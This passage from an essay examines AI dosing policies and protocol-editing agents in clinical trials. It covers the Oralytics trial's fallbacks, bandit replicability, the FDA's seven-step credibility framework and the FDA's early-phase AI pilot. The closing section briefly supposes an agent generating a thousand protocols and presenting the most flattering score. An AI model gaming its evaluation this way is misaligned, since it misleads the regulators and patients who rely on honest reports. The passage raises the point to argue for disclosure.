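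A similar study of dosing rules would be impractical if it measured accuracy. Yuan's penalised policy found the right dose about three percentage points less often than BOIN. Detecting a difference of that size would take more than 4,000 real trials of each method. It would also require knowing the right dose, which is known only in simulations. A study could count DLTs instead, but a rule can reduce DLTs by choosing doses too low to help anyone.

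A cheaper alternative for dosing rules is to run the policy alongside a real trial. Doctors follow the conventional rule while researchers record what the policy recommends. This can reveal software faults and alarming recommendations without putting anyone at risk, but it can't show what would have happened to patients if the doctors had followed the policy.

A prospective study is slow because each trial has to gain approval, enrol its patients and follow them up. If that takes three years and the study needs another two to collect 600 drafts, the results will arrive five years after the start, when the agent will be obsolete. ClinicalReTrial already uses a language model from 2024. If the developers update the agent during the study, the results won't apply to any single version of it.

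Sponsors would run the trials anyway, so the study's budget would only have to cover revisions, panels and follow-up. At $20,000 per trial, 600 trials would cost $12 million. Companies may also be unwilling to share draft protocols or leave a choice about an expensive trial to chance. A public funder that already supports many trials would be better placed to organise the study.

### What Oralytics required

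Some learning algorithms have already run in real trials, though with much lower stakes. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a registered trial of Oralytics, a programme that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants from dental clinics in Los Angeles.

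Each participant had a phone app and a toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm used the person's recent brushing and app use to decide whether the app should send a prompt before their usual brushing time. The reward was brushing quality, adjusted for each prompt's effect on later behaviour, because people can get used to frequent messages and ignore them. The algorithm learned one policy for everyone, since 140 decisions per person provide little data for learning individual policies, and updated it every Sunday.

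The US National Institutes of Health requires researchers to register the trials it funds in advance, including any algorithm that forms part of the treatment. If staff had changed the algorithm partway through, other scientists couldn't have known exactly what the trial had tested. The software therefore had to run for months without improvised repairs. An automated system monitored it for faults, and the team had specified three fallbacks beforehand:

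- If a phone didn't receive the latest schedule of prompts, it used the previous one. Each morning the software produced a schedule for the next 70 days, so a phone that lost its connection would still have one.
- If the software couldn't produce a schedule, it decided each prompt with the equivalent of a coin toss.
- If data were missing or malformed, the software stored what it had but didn't use it to update the policy.

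An engineering problem still caused the software to save data from seven participants incorrectly, and the researchers had to exclude them from the analysis.

These fallbacks are acceptable when the worst likely result is a badly timed message, but two of them would be dangerous with a drug. An old schedule could continue a dose that had just harmed someone, and a coin toss between doses would ignore the evidence. A dosing rule should instead pause the trial or fall back on a fixed table such as BOIN's.

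Data errors would also be more serious. If the target is 25% and the software misses one of two DLTs in six patients, BOIN raises the dose instead of lowering it. Staff should therefore check every DLT against the patient's medical record before the rule uses it.

Oralytics also illustrates a statistical problem with algorithms that learn from all participants together. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeating the same trial with such an algorithm can lead to opposite conclusions, however many people take part.

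Suppose prompts have no effect. In the first week, half the participants get prompts, and both halves have an average brushing score of about 10. The algorithm then sends prompts to 90% of people if the prompted half is slightly ahead and to 10% if it is slightly behind. In the second week, everyone's score rises to 12 for an unrelated reason. In half of such trials, an analyst who simply combines the two weeks will conclude that prompts raise the score by about 0.95, and in the other half that they lower it by about 0.95. A larger trial wouldn't help, because chance would still decide which half is ahead after the first week.

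Standard Thompson sampling can cause this problem. Oralytics uses a smoother version, in which a tiny difference between the groups changes the probability of a prompt only slightly. In a large trial of prompts that have no effect, the probability would stay close to 50%. Zhang and colleagues prove that many common analyses give consistent results with algorithms that settle on the same policy each time in a large enough trial. Anyone designing a rule that reacts to pooled results, including a frozen network, should check whether tiny differences in those results cause sudden jumps in probability.

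Trella and colleagues point out that their algorithm is part of the treatment, unlike one that changes the design of a trial. Their experience is therefore better evidence about how to run such software reliably than about whether a learned trial design is good.

### The FDA's seven steps, applied to a dosing policy

In January 2025, the FDA published *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft framework for judging whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular purpose. It contains recommendations, not legal requirements. The agency's drug centre still calls it a draft on its web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and no final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Newer documents may use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as FDA (2026) now does under an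 executive order.

The framework has seven steps. The table applies them to a company that wants to use a policy like Yuan's in a phase I cancer trial.

| Step | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Ask which dose the next three patients should get |
| 2. Define the context of use | State that the network proposes a dose based on the DLTs so far, and that doctors also consider blood levels of the drug and any late side effects |
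| 3. Assess the model's risk | Judge how much the decision depends on the network and how badly a wrong dose could harm someone |
| 4. Plan the tests | Describe the network, its reward and its training data, and set pass marks for accuracy and toxicity |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Test the frozen network, preferably after discussing the plan with the FDA |
| 6. Document the results | Report everything, including any departures from the plan |
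| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Use the network, restrict it, improve it or abandon it |

Step 3 rates the model's risk, which largely determines how much work the remaining steps involve. The FDA bases the rating on how much influence the model has relative to other evidence and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. In one of its examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which participants can go home after a dose rather than being observed for 24 hours. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A mistake could still be serious, but the model has less influence, so the risk is medium.

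A network that sets doses by itself clearly belongs in the high-risk group. The company might argue that the network's risk is only medium because a doctor approves each dose. That argument is strong only if the doctor has other evidence and uses it, because simply signing the network's recommendation adds no evidence.

In step 4, FDA asks for test data that are independent of the training data and suggests, for example, data from a different trial or health system. It is unclear how a policy trained on simulated patients would meet this standard. Newly simulated trials would not be in the training data, but they may share every assumption of the old ones. Records from real trials rest on different assumptions but don't show what would have happened at doses the patients didn't get. The company should test the policy on both kinds of data and include simulators built by outsiders.

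If people will work with the model, the FDA wants the company to test the people and the model together. For a model that recommends doses, doctors could work through simulated trials with its advice, some of it deliberately wrong. The company would learn how often the doctors catch a dangerous recommendation, which it can't learn by testing the model alone.

A failed test doesn't have to end the project. The FDA's options in step 7 include adding other evidence, strengthening the tests or the training data, adding controls and changing the modelling approach. For example, if the policy gives too many unsafe doses when side effects appear late, the company could wait longer between cohorts, retrain the network on drugs with late toxicities or switch to BOIN. It should repeat the tests on a retrained network, because Yuan's results varied noticeably between training runs that differed only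 in their seeds.

### Which design tools the framework covers

The framework applies when a model produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover drug discovery, or tools that only make work more efficient, such as software that drafts a regulatory submission, as long as those tools don't affect patient safety or the reliability of a study's results.

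The draft clearly covers a learned dosing rule. An agent that edits protocols is a harder case. Its developer could call it a drafting tool, since the FDA receives the finished protocol and never sees the agent's scores. The agent should still count as covered, because an edit that admits patients with weak kidneys affects their safety, and one that replaces an endpoint can affect what the results mean. The draft would be clearer if it said so. It does give sponsors FDA contacts for discussing AI in trial design before they submit a protocol.

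The draft leaves the protection of trial participants to other rules, and it doesn't explain how to decide whether a model counts as a medical device. It is also written for drugs, so a surgical trial or an app like Oralytics would need different guidance.

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have jointly published ten principles for using AI in drug development, dated January 2026. They include a risk-based approach, a clear context of use and management of the model throughout its life. The FDA describes them as principles that developers "can consider", so they add no new obligations. They are too general to settle practical questions, such as how many scenarios a dosing policy should pass.

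The EMA's own reflection paper, from 2024, also bases its expectations on risk. For late-stage trials, the agency expects sponsors to lock a model before opening the data that will test the drug. A frozen policy fits this expectation better than one that keeps learning from participants. In June 2026, officials from both agencies said their collaboration was influencing their AI policies, according to RAPS's *DIA*.

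### The FDA's pilot for early-phase trials

The FDA has also proposed a pilot programme to find out whether AI can improve early trials. In April 2026 it asked for advice in *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information*. Possible uses include dose escalation, adaptive designs and patient selection. The FDA also asked how to measure AI's impact on side effects and on the time it takes to detect a safety problem.

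One of the notice's questions is what to compare AI-supported trials with, such as past trials, current trials without AI, or simulations. Past trials are a poor comparison, because AI would get the credit for any improvement that was happening anyway. Current trials without AI are better, but sponsors may choose to use AI in trials they expect to go well. Randomly assigning trials to use AI or not would solve both problems, but the notice doesn't mention it.

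Comparing decisions made with AI to traditional ones helps find cases to investigate, but agreement between them is a poor measure of quality. A policy that always agreed with the usual rule would offer no improvement, and a disagreement doesn't show which decision was better.

*FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that almost 240 organisations and individuals responded to the FDA's notice. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, said it was unclear whether the main aim was to promote AI or to give the FDA trial data in real time. The confusion is understandable, because the notice describes a pilot of AI while the FDA's press release describes a pilot of real-time trials. According to RAPS, the agency announced the pilot together with two trials, run with AstraZeneca and Amgen, that report data to the FDA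 as they arrive.

BIO also asked whether sponsors should disclose the use of AI in protocols and consent forms, and whether an AI recommendation about dosing would require a protocol amendment. A sensible policy would require an amendment when the rule is replaced or retrained, but not when a recommendation comes from a frozen rule already in the protocol. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents large drug companies, asked how the FDA would protect trade secrets. It also wanted any AI that the agency uses in the pilot to meet the same standards as the companies' AI, with human review before it influences a decision.

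The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked which gap in regulation the pilot was meant to fill, and pointed out that not every decision benefits from speed. It also thought the proposed length of three to six months was short, and for dose escalation it is too short. A trial of 24 patients in cohorts of three, with 28 days of observation after each cohort, takes more than seven months even if every patient enrols immediately. A three-to-six-month pilot could cover part of such a trial but couldn't show whether the final dose was right.

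In April, the FDA said that the pilot would start that summer, but it is unclear whether it has started. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had both left by late July. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, who was a contact for the 2025 draft when she worked at the FDA, said it was unclear who was now leading the agency's work on AI.

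### Whether the requirements are too heavy or too light

Some of these requirements can seem excessive for an agent that only suggests changes to a protocol. Experts, an ethics committee and a regulator will review the resulting protocol, and a bad eligibility rule is just as dangerous when a person writes it. Sponsors aren't asked to document how their medical directors learned to design trials. A small company would need weeks to prepare a full description of a network's architecture and training settings, and most reviewers couldn't use it to judge the protocol.

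The opposite view is that the rules are too light because they rely on reviewers who often miss things. The FDA's framework isn't binding, and the sponsor makes the first assessment of its own model's risk. A sponsor could classify its agent as a drafting tool and not disclose that the agent had searched thousands of designs. The framework doesn't specifically require a prospective study, even for a high-risk model. An agent can also produce a thousand protocols and pick the one with the most flattering score, which a human designer can't do.

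The objection to heavy requirements is stronger for a protocol-editing agent than for a learned dosing rule, because reviewers can read the whole protocol but can't read every decision a network might make. For the protocol agent, the reward it was trained on, the number of designs it scored and the changes it made matter more than its architecture. A sponsor could report these in a few pages, and should have to whenever the edits affect safety or the meaning of the results. A learned dosing rule should go through all seven steps, including tests on simulators built by outsiders, because once the trial starts, a mistake can reach a patient before anyone has reviewed that decision.
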